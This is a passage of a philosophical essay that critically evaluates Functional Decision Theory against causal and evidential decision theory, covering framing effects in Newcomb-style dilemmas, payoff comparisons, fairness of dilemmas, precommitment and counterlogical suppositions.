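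That second result is strange, but FDT was designed to draw this kind of distinction. The result violates the principle that two predictions should lead to the same choice if they are equally accurate and always match. That principle is also more theoretical than the judgement about the bomb, and someone who smokes in the Smoking Lesion and takes one box in Newcomb's problem has already given up something close to it.

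MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. In a series of cases that runs from a lesion-like process to a full simulation, each only slightly different from the one before, FDT switches at some point from taking two boxes to taking one. Commenters replied that every theory has such switches, just as someone choosing between two hotels will change her mind when one becomes a penny cheaper than the other.

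But when the hotel prices are nearly equal, it hardly matters which hotel she chooses. FDT's switch is like this only if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, so that the value of one-boxing rises gradually along the series. If a process either depends on the agent's procedure or doesn't, a tiny physical change could alter the value of taking one box by hundreds of thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a theory of subjunctive dependence that would settle this. (MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm.)

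### Framing

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more general reply to verdicts that go against FDT. Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay the driver but that one should take both visible boxes. Since the two cases have the same structure, one of these intuitions must be mistaken. They suggest that the way the stories are told influences people. Readers picture someone dying in the desert in the first case and money left in a box in the second. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't trust such easily swayed intuitions much.

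This is an undercutting defeater for the intuition that one should take both boxes. But it equally undercuts the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay, which is one of the more attractive intuitions in FDT's favour. Because the dollars stand for everything the agent cares about, the reader has to imagine a hitchhiker who cares about keeping her word or repaying the driver only as far as the $1,000 already reflects it. That is hard, and many people who say she should pay are probably making a moral judgement.

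One way to decide which intuition to trust is to remove the features of a case that might be distorting it. A commenter on Schwarz's post proposed a case that does this, and Schwarz tidied it up. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks him to give back $9 and convinces him that she chose the amount by working out what FDT would recommend. She gave him $20 because it amused her that FDT would recommend returning the $9. If FDT had recommended keeping the money, she would have given him only $10. Under FDT, returning the $9 is therefore worth $11 and keeping it is worth $10, so Fred should return it.

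Fred hasn't promised anything, Alice hasn't saved his life, and there is no million dollars to make him look greedy. Most people would presumably tell him to keep his money. The sleepers example also has the hitchhiker's structure without a promise or anyone to repay, and intuition goes against FDT there too. Both examples have their own distractions, since Alice's whim is silly and cutting off a leg is gruesome, but they suggest that framing misleads people in the hitchhiker case rather than in the Transparent Newcomb problem.

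People's reaction to the bomb might also seem to be a framing effect. One commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests that people react badly to tiny chances of horrible outcomes. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid them $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although they take much greater risks every day. The commenter recommends replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine.

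This is a sensible test, but the intuition seems to survive it. Suppose that Left carries a $1,000 fine if the predictor expected the agent to take Right, that Right still costs $100, and that the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Being disposed to take Left costs $10 on average, and being disposed to take Right costs about $100. An FDT agent will therefore take Left even when she can see that the fine is in place, and pay $1,000 instead of $100. Nobody gets burned, and one in a hundred agents who would take Left ends up in this position, so the case is neither horrifying nor especially rare. The bias the commenter describes also concerns small chances, and someone who can already see the bomb or the fine isn't facing a small chance of it.

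## Utility in the standard dilemmas as a test of a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some of FDT's verdicts look odd. They defend the theory mainly by arguing that people who follow it get more of what they want. They measure a theory by the average utility its followers would get if they faced a dilemma repeatedly.

A test that repeats a dilemma needs rounds that don't affect one another. If one agent met the same predictor every week, and the predictor learned from her earlier choices, taking one box this week would make the predictor more likely to fill next week's box, so even CDT would recommend it. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning a decision theory to each of several thousand people, sending each person through the dilemma once, and comparing the average results for each theory. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) describes an approach of this kind,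 in which decision theorists invent theories as engineers would and then test them much as pharmaceutical scientists test medicines.

### What each theory's followers earn

The figures below are based on the assumptions that the predictor in Newcomb's problem and the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker are right 99% of the time, that 20% of people have the smoking lesion, that 1% of houses have termites, and that the traveller in Death in Damascus values survival at $1,000.

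| Dilemma | CDT agents | EDT agents | FDT agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes: $11,000 | take one box: $990,000 | take one box: $990,000 |
| Smoking Lesion | smoke: $795,000 | refrain: $794,000 | smoke: $795,000 |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker | wouldn't pay: −$990,000 | wouldn't pay: −$990,000 | pay: −$10,990 |
| XOR Blackmail | refuse: −$10,000 | pay: −$10,990 | refuse: −$10,000 |
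| Random Coin | go without the coin: $0 | buy the coin: $499 | buy the coin: $499 |

FDT agents come first or joint first in every row, so no mixture of these five dilemmas would leave them behind. The order of the other two theories depends on the mixture. EDT agents gain $979,000 on CDT agents in each Newcomb problem and lose $990 to them in each case of XOR Blackmail, so they come out ahead unless XOR Blackmail is about a thousand times as common. (The Smoking Lesion row assumes that the tickle defence fails. If it works, EDT agents smoke too.)

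The argument from this record to FDT runs roughly as follows:

1. If followers of one theory get more utility than followers of another across fair dilemmas, that is a strong reason to think that the first is the better theory of rational choice.
2. In every fair dilemma that anyone has described, FDT agents do at least as well as CDT and EDT agents.
3. In some fair dilemmas, such as Parfit's Hitchhiker, they do better than both.
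4. So there is a strong reason to think that FDT is a better theory than CDT or EDT.

The second premise generalises from known cases, and Yudkowsky and Soares are fairly careful about it. They say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses, and that they don't know whether another theory would do even better.

The first premise generalises an older argument against two-boxing, known as "why ain'cha rich?". *Richness and rationality* (2018) calls it one of the most prominent objections to CDT. According to this argument, CDT can't be adequate because it foreseeably leaves people worse off than those who decide in some other way. One-boxers originally used the argument to support EDT, but it is not very convincing there. Greene argues that EDT agents getting rich in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise. When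 the boxes are transparent, for example, EDT agents take both and end up poor. FDT agents succeed in both versions. Yudkowsky and Soares think that philosophers resorted to dominance to choose between CDT and EDT only because neither theory consistently did better, and that FDT makes this unnecessary.

They also appeal to what we want for other people. They say everyone can agree that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that if some other theory were correct, a loving parent might have to hide the textbooks that teach it. MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that this depends on her circumstances. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope to hear that she follows EDT, presumably because not smoking would be a sign that she doesn't have the gene.

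This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's wording, since EDT evaluates options by asking what would be great news, and they reject EDT. But their argument doesn't need the word "news". In the trial, a lottery decides which theory each agent follows, so following EDT is no sign of good genes. Agents assigned FDT still get rich in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examines them after the lottery. The table therefore measures the effects of adopting a theory, which even a causal decision theorist should care about.

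### Binding oneself beforehand

CDT agents do care about those effects. Before the predictor examines her, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for a contract that forced her to take one box. Yudkowsky compares this contract with one that would force her to refrain from smoking in the Smoking Lesion. She would refuse the second contract even if it were free, because refraining does nothing for her health. Two-boxers sometimes argue that refraining is obviously silly and that one-boxing must be silly too, since the two problems have the same structure. The contracts are a good reply because they show that a CDT agent treats the problems differently if she is offered the contracts early enough.

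Yudkowsky and Soares go further, saying that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it. Commitments take foresight and often cost money. An FDT agent gets their benefits without the foresight or the expense.

The step from "it is rational to commit to an act" to "it is rational to perform it" is doubtful. Suppose a shopkeeper can fit a time lock to her safe, so that nobody can make her open it at night. Fitting the lock would be sensible, since burglars who knew about it would stay away. But if she forgot to fit it and a burglar is now pointing a gun at her, the lock's advantages seem to give her no reason to refuse to open the safe. A defender of FDT would say that it depends on why the burglar came. If he robs only people he expects to give in, and he is seldom wrong, then refusing keeps burglars away from people like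 her. FDT treats blackmail the same way, so someone who rejects its verdict there will also reject the step from committing to acting.

A related argument is that the correct decision theory should recommend its own use. Suppose that at nine o'clock a CDT agent can rewrite how she makes decisions. CDT recommends that she become someone who takes one box from any predictor who examines her after nine, but still takes both boxes from a predictor who examined her at eight. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if it recommends that its followers stop using it as soon as possible. Simon Burgess and Joyce accept that CDT has this consequence, but hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

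CDT can explain the seemingly arbitrary nine o'clock cut-off, since the rewriting starts to have effects then. Also, no theory recommends its own use in every situation. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, as in a world MacAskill imagines, FDT would presumably recommend that people stop following it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT endorses itself in fair problems, so this argument, like the argument from utility, depends on what makes a problem fair.

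### Paying not to know

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off, because she can always ignore it. An EDT agent would violate this principle by paying for a blindfold in the Transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents never assign negative value to information, as a side effect of acting as they would have committed themselves to act.

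CDT agents would sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose a CDT agent learns that the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail is about to predict her behaviour. If she can read her post, she will pay when the letter comes, so the blackmailer will target her and she will lose $1,000. If a friend burns all her letters unread, she can't respond to a threat, so a perfect predictor won't make one. She would therefore pay her friend almost $1,000 to burn them. An FDT agent wouldn't, because she would refuse the demand even if she read the letter.

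This is an advantage of FDT, but it isn't clear that CDT agents are irrational. The economists' principle is most plausible for someone whose surroundings don't react to what she knows. In a game against other people, a player can be worse off if her opponents know she is well informed, and sensible players take this into account. No theory can avoid every such case either. If a predictor gave a million dollars to people she expected not to look inside a certain envelope, everyone would have a reason to leave it closed.

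Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments get their force from the argument from utility, as laid out in the table. If binding or blindfolding oneself were a good way to get more utility, they say, it would be reasonable to endorse those practices.

### Whether Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality

Two-boxers have an old answer to "why ain'cha rich?". Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million in front of them when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had reached the same conclusion, and Joyce defends it too. On this view, an agent who does her best with bad options isn't irrational just because someone else received better ones.

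Yudkowsky and Soares answer with alphabetical decision theory, which nobody believes and which tells an agent to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers usually do badly, but they would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. We wouldn't conclude that the theory is correct, because we already know from other dilemmas that it gives bad advice. In the same way, a two-boxer can dismiss EDT's winnings if she has already rejected EDT because of the Smoking Lesion. But she can't dismiss FDT's winnings this way without some independent reason to think that FDT is irrational, since whether one-boxing is irrational is the question in dispute.

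They also deny that the two predictors are alike, because the first rewards people for how they make decisions, while Newcomb's predictor considers only what they will decide. She would even reward an alphabetical decision theorist who took one box because "one" comes before "two".

I think both replies succeed against Lewis's answer when it stands alone.

The standard dilemmas don't show that FDT is free of independent faults. Someone who is confident that an agent shouldn't take a box with a bomb in it has the same kind of evidence against FDT that the Smoking Lesion was supposed to supply against EDT. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard, she may then say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

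Other critics object to the comparison itself. Schwarz imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence about which theory is correct, because the groups didn't face the same choice. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, develops the objection as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Erica thinks that long-run riches are evidence of rationality as long as people face the same choice repeatedly and always choose the same way. Chloe answers that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. Chloe eventually gives up the familiar versions of CDT for a new causal theory, and concludes that the mark of rationality is how much wealth people create, not how much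 they end up with.

This objection is strong for some rows of the table and weak for others. It fits Parfit's Hitchhiker very well, since the driver leaves most CDT agents in the desert, where they never get to choose whether to pay. The few who reach the city do better than FDT agents by keeping their $1,000. But the objection doesn't fit Random Coin. Every traveller who refuses the coin and dies in one city could have gone to the other for free and lived, so she can't say that only someone else had the chance to survive. If utility in the dilemmas counts against CDT at all, Random Coin is the best evidence, though it is the least dramatic row of the table.

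### The choice of dilemmas

The five dilemmas are a small, non-random sample. Ahmed devised Random Coin as a problem for CDT, and Soares and a colleague devised XOR Blackmail as a problem for EDT. The table contains no case by a critic of FDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that for almost any pair of theories, you can construct a case in which one does better on average than the other. His example is a series of choices in which EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents.

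FDT keeps its lead when the table includes Bomb, a case raised by its critics, because agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. By this measure, the case that many people find most damaging to FDT counts in its favour. A defender may conclude that the intuition about the bomb is mistaken, but a critic will conclude that the measure is, since a theory can score well on it while requiring someone to burn to death for no gain.

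FDT does worse than CDT in two of the cases Schwarz discusses. In Procreation, the brother who follows CDT is happier than the brother who follows FDT. In the case of Alice and Fred, Fred returns $9 of Alice's $20 if he follows FDT. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20, which Alice still pays him because she is interested in what FDT recommends, not in what he will do.

A different worry is that the dilemmas are too rare to matter. Schwarz thinks that situations like the Transparent Newcomb problem practically never arise in a world like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that everyday life is full of similar problems. They also expect AI systems to face them often, because programs are easier to copy and predict than people. In one of their examples, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. FDT agents vote, because they know the others will reason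 as they do. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that ten CDT agents would not vote unless they were already convinced the others would.

That overstates the difference. Voting is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000 to a CDT agent, where p is her credence that the other nine will all vote, so she votes if p is above one in a thousand. She would vote, for example, if she thought each of the others had an independent 47% chance of voting. CDT agents can all stay home if each is nearly certain that someone else won't vote, but they can just as easily settle on voting.

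Their other example is someone who would gain $1,000,000 in utility from getting fit, which takes a few dozen gym visits, but who would pay $1,000 to skip each visit. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent always stays at home because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for going later, while an FDT agent sees that next week's decision will resemble this week's. But going to the gym also helps form a habit, and a CDT agent takes that effect into account. These examples show that FDT is sometimes useful in ordinary life, though the gains seem much smaller than those in the table.

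### Three ways to keep score

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) doubt that "winning" can settle which theory to accept. They argue that, without further assumptions, every way of making the word precise either counts a very wide range of decisions as rational or sets a goal that has nothing to do with what we ultimately want. In a comment on *Winning isn't enough*, they say the whole question is what it means to perform better under uncertainty. Another commenter adds that a precise definition of winning would already contain a decision theory.

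The five dilemmas bear this out. Yudkowsky and Soares compare everyone who enters a dilemma, whatever happens to them in it. One could instead compare people who have seen the same things, such as those who have already received the predictor's letter. Or one could compare people for whom everything their act can't affect is the same, such as those with a million dollars in the box. The leaders under each method are:

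| Who is compared | Newcomb's problem | Smoking Lesion | Parfit's Hitchhiker | XOR Blackmail | Random Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who enters | EDT, FDT | CDT, FDT | FDT | CDT, FDT | EDT, FDT |
| People who have seen the same things | EDT, FDT | CDT, FDT | CDT, EDT | EDT | EDT, FDT |
| People for whom the settled facts are the same | CDT | CDT, FDT | CDT, EDT | CDT, FDT | CDT |

CDT and FDT each have a method of comparing utility under which they lead or tie in all five dilemmas, and EDT has one under which it does so in all but the Smoking Lesion. In XOR Blackmail, for instance, EDT wins if we compare only people who received the letter, because those who pay have no termites. Yudkowsky and Soares reject dominance as a neutral test because every theory has its own version of it. They prefer to ask how much utility each theory's followers tend to get in practice, but that test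 doesn't seem neutral either.

How natural each of the three methods is depends on the case. Comparing people for whom the settled facts are the same makes sense in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who is right 99% of the time leaves some two-boxers with a full box. In Random Coin, the same comparison requires us to imagine travellers whom Death has predicted wrongly, and there aren't any. A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* argues similarly, in defence of "winning", that choosing an act can rule out the situation in which one seemed to be choosing it, so we should count only the possibilities that can really occur.

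That is a good reason to distrust CDT's method when the predictor is infallible. When the predictor is fallible, all the possibilities can occur, and the commenter's advice is no longer a reason to prefer either method. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. He says in a comment on *On Functional Decision Theory* that selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents by that test. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

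### Fair dilemmas

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents do better in *fair* dilemmas, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma at hand. They don't extend the claim to all dilemmas, because one can rig a dilemma against any theory, so no theory can come first in all of them. For example, a mind reader could give a million dollars to anyone who follows EDT, or to anyone who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would miss out. Newcomb's problem itself is fair by their standard, they say, because the predictor doesn't care how or why someone takes one box.

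But they admit that they can't define fairness precisely, and they give an example that shows why. Suppose anyone who does the same thing as a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, has to pay a fine. For instance, each player presses a red or a green button, and pays $100 if the copy presses the same one. Fiona always pays, because the copy follows the same procedure and so presses the same button. A CDT agent who can work out what the copy will do presses the other button and pays nothing.

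The rules of this game don't mention decision theories. The fine depends only on which buttons the player and the copy press, so every player who makes the same choice gets the same result. The game therefore seems to meet the definition of fairness, yet it is obviously unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with a CDT agent's result in a different game, where the fine is for doing the same thing as a copy of the CDT agent. The CDT agent can't win that game either. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether there always is one.

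Their suggestion helps with some cases. Alice's payment depends on what FDT recommends, whatever kind of agent Fred is. If it depended on what Fred himself would do, a CDT agent would receive $10 and keep it, and an FDT agent would end up with $11. Newcomb's problem doesn't need this change, because the predictor already examines whoever is playing.

However, the world doesn't adjust itself in this way. If many people followed FDT, and others learned to exploit its recommendations, someone who followed CDT might actually do better. It would be little comfort to an FDT agent that a CDT agent would have done just as badly in a corresponding world where everyone exploited CDT. Whether one should adopt a theory depends on the dilemmas one is likely to face, including unfair ones.

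In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also questions what it means for the outcome to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. If it means that her behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT agents will often do best in fair dilemmas. If it means that the outcome would be different if she acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. He sees a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair dilemmas, but thinks it is tailored to FDT.

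An ordinary notion of fairness probably favours Yudkowsky and Soares in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor makes everyone the same offer and nobody has to hold a particular theory to benefit from it. But that isn't enough to support the second premise of their argument, which is about *every* fair dilemma. Without a definition of fairness, we can't check whether a case in which FDT loses is a counterexample or an unfair case.

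### Acts and dispositions

Even if FDT is the best theory to adopt, it may not follow that the acts it recommends are rational. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do badly. She needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. CDT and EDT are meant to be criteria for which acts are rational, while Yudkowsky and Soares's measure is for evaluating decision procedures, so in MacAskill's view the theories aren't really competing.

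He adds that none of the three theories is the best procedure for making decisions. Nobody could do the calculations they require for every decision, and a person who tried would do worse than someone with a few good habits. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their agents are idealised, and that they expect people who roughly follow each theory to have strengths and weaknesses similar to those of its idealised agent.

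MacAskill recommends global CDT, which applies CDT to everything, including acts, dispositions and kinds of person. It implies that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that it may be best to be someone who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what one is like. A cooperator then acts irrationally because of a rational disposition. Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of cooperation another way, by changing what the agent cares about. Suppose each twin in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma cares about the other's money as much as her own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 to her and defecting $1,001,000. If the other defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000. CDT then recommends cooperating. Schwarz would design a successful agent for a world like ours to follow CDT and care about others.

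Yudkowsky and Soares want the word "rational" to apply to decision procedures that our best theory of action endorses. They think the act matters in practice, because the driver rescues only people who will actually pay. That is true, and it is slightly awkward for global CDT. On that theory, the hitchhiker should be someone who will pay, yet paying is a mistake once she reaches the city. She can't follow both pieces of advice, but they answer different questions. She can regret having to pay and still be glad to have the disposition that makes her do it.

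A compromise is to let decision theory tell us which acts are rational and treat FDT as advice about which acts to commit ourselves to, even though some of them will be irrational when the time comes. An agent could make one general commitment now to do any act that it would have been good to bind herself to in advance. She would then pay the driver and refuse blackmail without having to believe that she can influence the past. The table is much better evidence for this advice than for FDT as a theory of rational acts, because it measures how well people do when they have a disposition before anyone predicts their behaviour.

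People can bind themselves like this to some extent, as when they resolve to get up early and then do so without reconsidering. It is less clear that a resolution could survive the sight of a bomb. And a CDT agent has no reason to make the commitment as general as FDT requires. The predictor in Bomb ran her simulation long ago, so committing now to take Left can't influence whether there is a bomb in it. CDT would recommend a commitment that covers only future predictions. One could reply that leaving out past predictions will rarely matter, because hardly anyone has predicted us closely so far. But then FDT and CDT would give nearly the same practical advice to anyone deciding now how to behave in future. They would still disagree about someone who never made a commitment and is already in the city, and the averages in the table can't settle what she should do.

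## Simplicity and generality as reasons to prefer a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend FDT because it gets its results from a single simple rule. Philosophers of science call features like simplicity *theoretical virtues* because they give some reason to accept a theory. A decision theory is simple if it has few independent rules and few primitives, which are notions it uses without explaining them. It is general if one rule gives a verdict in every well-formed decision problem. Philosophers' lists of virtues differ. According to *Comparative Decision Theory*, a survey of ways to choose between theories, Quine and Ullian's list and Lycan's both include generality, and Kuhn's "broad scope" may mean the same thing.

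A problem is well-formed only if someone could face it. Suppose an accurate predictor fills a transparent box if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. An agent could resolve to take only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Either prediction would then be wrong, so no predictor could be accurate about that agent in this problem. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, recommend making the prediction depend on the agent's rule for responding to observations, not on the agent's act. The Transparent Newcomb problem is well-formed because the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

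### Fitting a curve and fitting a norm

Suppose a scientist has measured ten points that lie close to a straight line. She can draw the line, which misses most of the points slightly, or find a curve with ten adjustable numbers that passes through all of them. The line will usually predict an eleventh point better, because her measurements contain errors and the curve fits those errors along with the trend.

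Intuitions about cases are a little like measurements, in that some of them are probably mistaken. A decision theory with a separate clause for every case could match all our intuitions, including the mistaken ones. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a modest version of this, in which someone does better than followers of either CDT or EDT by using EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the smoking lesion problem. But she would need some way to tell which theory to use in a new case. FDT gives the same two verdicts without switching.

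The comparison with science gives only limited support for preferring simpler theories. A new measurement can show that a scientist drew the wrong line through the data, but a new dilemma only gives us another intuition to compare with the theory. Physicists have also found simple laws often enough to have some reason to expect more, while decision theorists have no such record.

A better reason to want simplicity in a norm is that exceptions need justifying. If a theory treats two similar cases differently, its defenders should be able to explain which difference between the cases matters, beyond saying that the rule has an exception. Even DiGiovanni, who gives no weight to intuitive verdicts, could accept this. But this reason counts only against arbitrary distinctions, and a complicated theory might have a good reason for every distinction it draws.

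Simplicity and generality aren't worth much by themselves. Alphabetical decision theory, which recommends the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, is simpler than CDT, EDT or FDT and gives a verdict whenever the options have names, but its advice is terrible. Simplicity has to be weighed against evidence from cases. Suppose someone finds FDT three times as credible as some patched-up causal theory because FDT is simpler. She also thinks the intuition against taking the box with the bomb is ten times as likely to seem compelling if the causal theory is true as if FDT is. After taking that intuition into account, she should favour the causal theory by ten to three.

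### One rule for individual choices and games

FDT's formula differs from CDT's only in where the agent intervenes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this makes several additions to the older theories unnecessary. An FDT agent doesn't need the tickle defence to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, or a binding promise to get a lift out of the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker.

FDT agents don't need a special account of deliberation in Death in Damascus. Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways a CDT agent's deliberation could go. He could keep believing that he will stay while he rides to Aleppo, revise his beliefs over and over until Death arrives, give up after a set number of revisions, or settle into a deliberative equilibrium. CDT's formula doesn't determine which of these he does. An FDT agent compares dying in Damascus with paying to die in Aleppo, and stays in Damascus.

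Yudkowsky and Soares also object that EDT can't evaluate an act that the agent is certain she won't do, which would make the theory less general. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that many people have argued that probabilities conditional on such an act can be defined. If they are right, the objection applies only to one formulation of EDT.

The more ambitious claim is that FDT covers both individual choice and game theory with one rule. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing only her own. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. An FDT agent treats the other player's choice as she would treat a prediction, rather than looking for an equilibrium.

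This works well for an exact twin, but most players are neither twins nor completely unrelated. Let r be the chance that the other player's choice would match whatever the agent's procedure returned, and suppose that otherwise his choice is independent of it. With the payoffs in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is better than defecting by r × $1,000,000 − $1,000 on average, so an FDT agent cooperates if r is above one in a thousand. Two strangers who took the same economics course might have that much in common. FDT uses the same formula for twins and strangers, but it provides no way to work out r.

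FDT's generality also depends on how fully a problem is described. Levinstein and Soares had to specify how the lesion affects people's reasoning before they could derive a verdict from FDT in Murder Lesion, and FDT's verdict in Psychopath Button depends on what makes someone a psychopath. With CDT or EDT, one can evaluate both acts in each problem from the original description.

### Supposing what is logically impossible

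To use FDT's formula, an agent needs a graph showing what depends on her procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that derived these dependencies by revising her credences on the supposition that any given logical sentence was true. She could use it to calculate, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they assume that she already has the graph.

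Schwarz explains why it is hard to define what would be the case if a logical or mathematical truth were false. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT in fact recommends one box, and we reason in this way from the supposition that it recommends two, we can conclude that box B would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square. MacAskill has a similar worry about the calculators. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so when he tries to imagine that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines a world without atoms, in which nothing has any value.

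Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. They also point out that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded. But mathematicians don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may be nearly certain that her procedure returns "one box" and still has to suppose that it doesn't. She is more like someone who knows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336 and wonders what 6288 + 1049 would be if the first sum were 7337.

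Schwarz raises the same difficulty about FDT. He asks whether FDT would still have returned the same acts in all other problems if it had returned a different act in one. If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of acting differently in some unrelated problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an agent can't avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. The predictor examined the function that the agent really uses, so the agent would still have to suppose that this function had behaved differently.

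Schwarz suggests supposing instead that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in the situation at hand. This supposition is possible, and it seems to be enough for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examined what kind of agent she is. It doesn't seem to be enough for the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because if she were the kind of agent who cooperates, her twin might still be the kind who defects, unless we add that the two would have remained alike. So FDT may need counterlogicals mainly for its treatment of copies.

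The gap also weakens a formal argument for FDT. Joyce's representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it applies to FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that an agent's credences stay coherent when she supposes something, and they don't if she supposes something that arithmetic rules out while remaining certain of basic arithmetic. The theorem also assumes that when she evaluates an act, she supposes that she does it. In the blackmail case, an FDT agent who supposes that her procedure returns "refuse" concludes that she would probably never receive a demand, and so would never refuse one.

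### Calculators with different notations

FDT also needs an account of when two processes depend on the same procedure. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of its answer exactly when ours wouldn't. For 6288 + 1048, ours displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign means that a number is positive, they run the same algorithm in different notations. The foreign calculator is physically the same on either interpretation.

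This example is a weak objection because subjunctive dependence doesn't require two systems to run exactly the same algorithm. On both interpretations, the foreign calculator works out 6288 + 1048 and would have displayed something else if the sum had been different. Similarly, a predictor could record her predictions in code without making them independent of the agent.

MacAskill's more general argument is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if one can map its states onto the algorithm's steps. With enough freedom in choosing the map, many processes run many algorithms. Some part of the US economy might happen to match an FDT agent's decision procedure, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice between two boxes.

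Demski agrees, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, that a successful account must rule this out. He thinks we need such an account anyway, because whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on which computations occur in it. He also suggests that an agent's view of what depends on her procedure could be subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are, though he admits that more indeterminacy is worse than less. That might make FDT usable. But two FDT agents with the same evidence and preferences could then disagree about what to do because they had drawn different graphs, and the simple formula would not determine which was right.

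### From correlation to simulation

These gaps affect FDT's verdicts in versions of Newcomb's problem. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing is better than two-boxing by r × $1,000,000 − $1,000, where r is now the amount by which the chance of a full box would rise if the agent's procedure returned "one box" instead of "two boxes". If the predictor looks only at eye colour, r is zero, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor simulates the agent with 99% accuracy, r is 0.98 and one-boxing is better by $979,000.

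Many predictors would fall between these two. MacAskill mentions one who paints a box green because she knows green is the agent's favourite colour, and another who knows how the agent has acted before. He thinks neither is running anything like the agent's algorithm. That seems right about the first predictor. But the agent's past choices came from her decision procedure, so if it had been different, those choices might have been different too. How different they would have been depends on how similar those choices were to this one.

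Even a prediction based on nationality might depend slightly on the agent's decision. Demski imagines that a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is why a particular Scot takes both boxes. If she had decided differently, perhaps the others who read it would have too. He doubts that this would be enough to change a prediction based on what Scots usually do. But an FDT agent needs only a chance above one in a thousand that the prediction would change to take just one box, and she can't determine from the theory whether the chance is that high.

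MacAskill uses a series of cases to argue that FDT draws an arbitrary line. In the first, a process like the smoking lesion gives people a tendency to take one box and also causes there to be money in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In the next, someone inspects the process and puts the money in the box if she sees that the process will lead the agent to take only that box. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to recommend one-boxing here, because there is now a predictor. But they don't have to if the process doesn't depend on how the agent decides, because inspecting it is then no different from looking at the agent's eyes.

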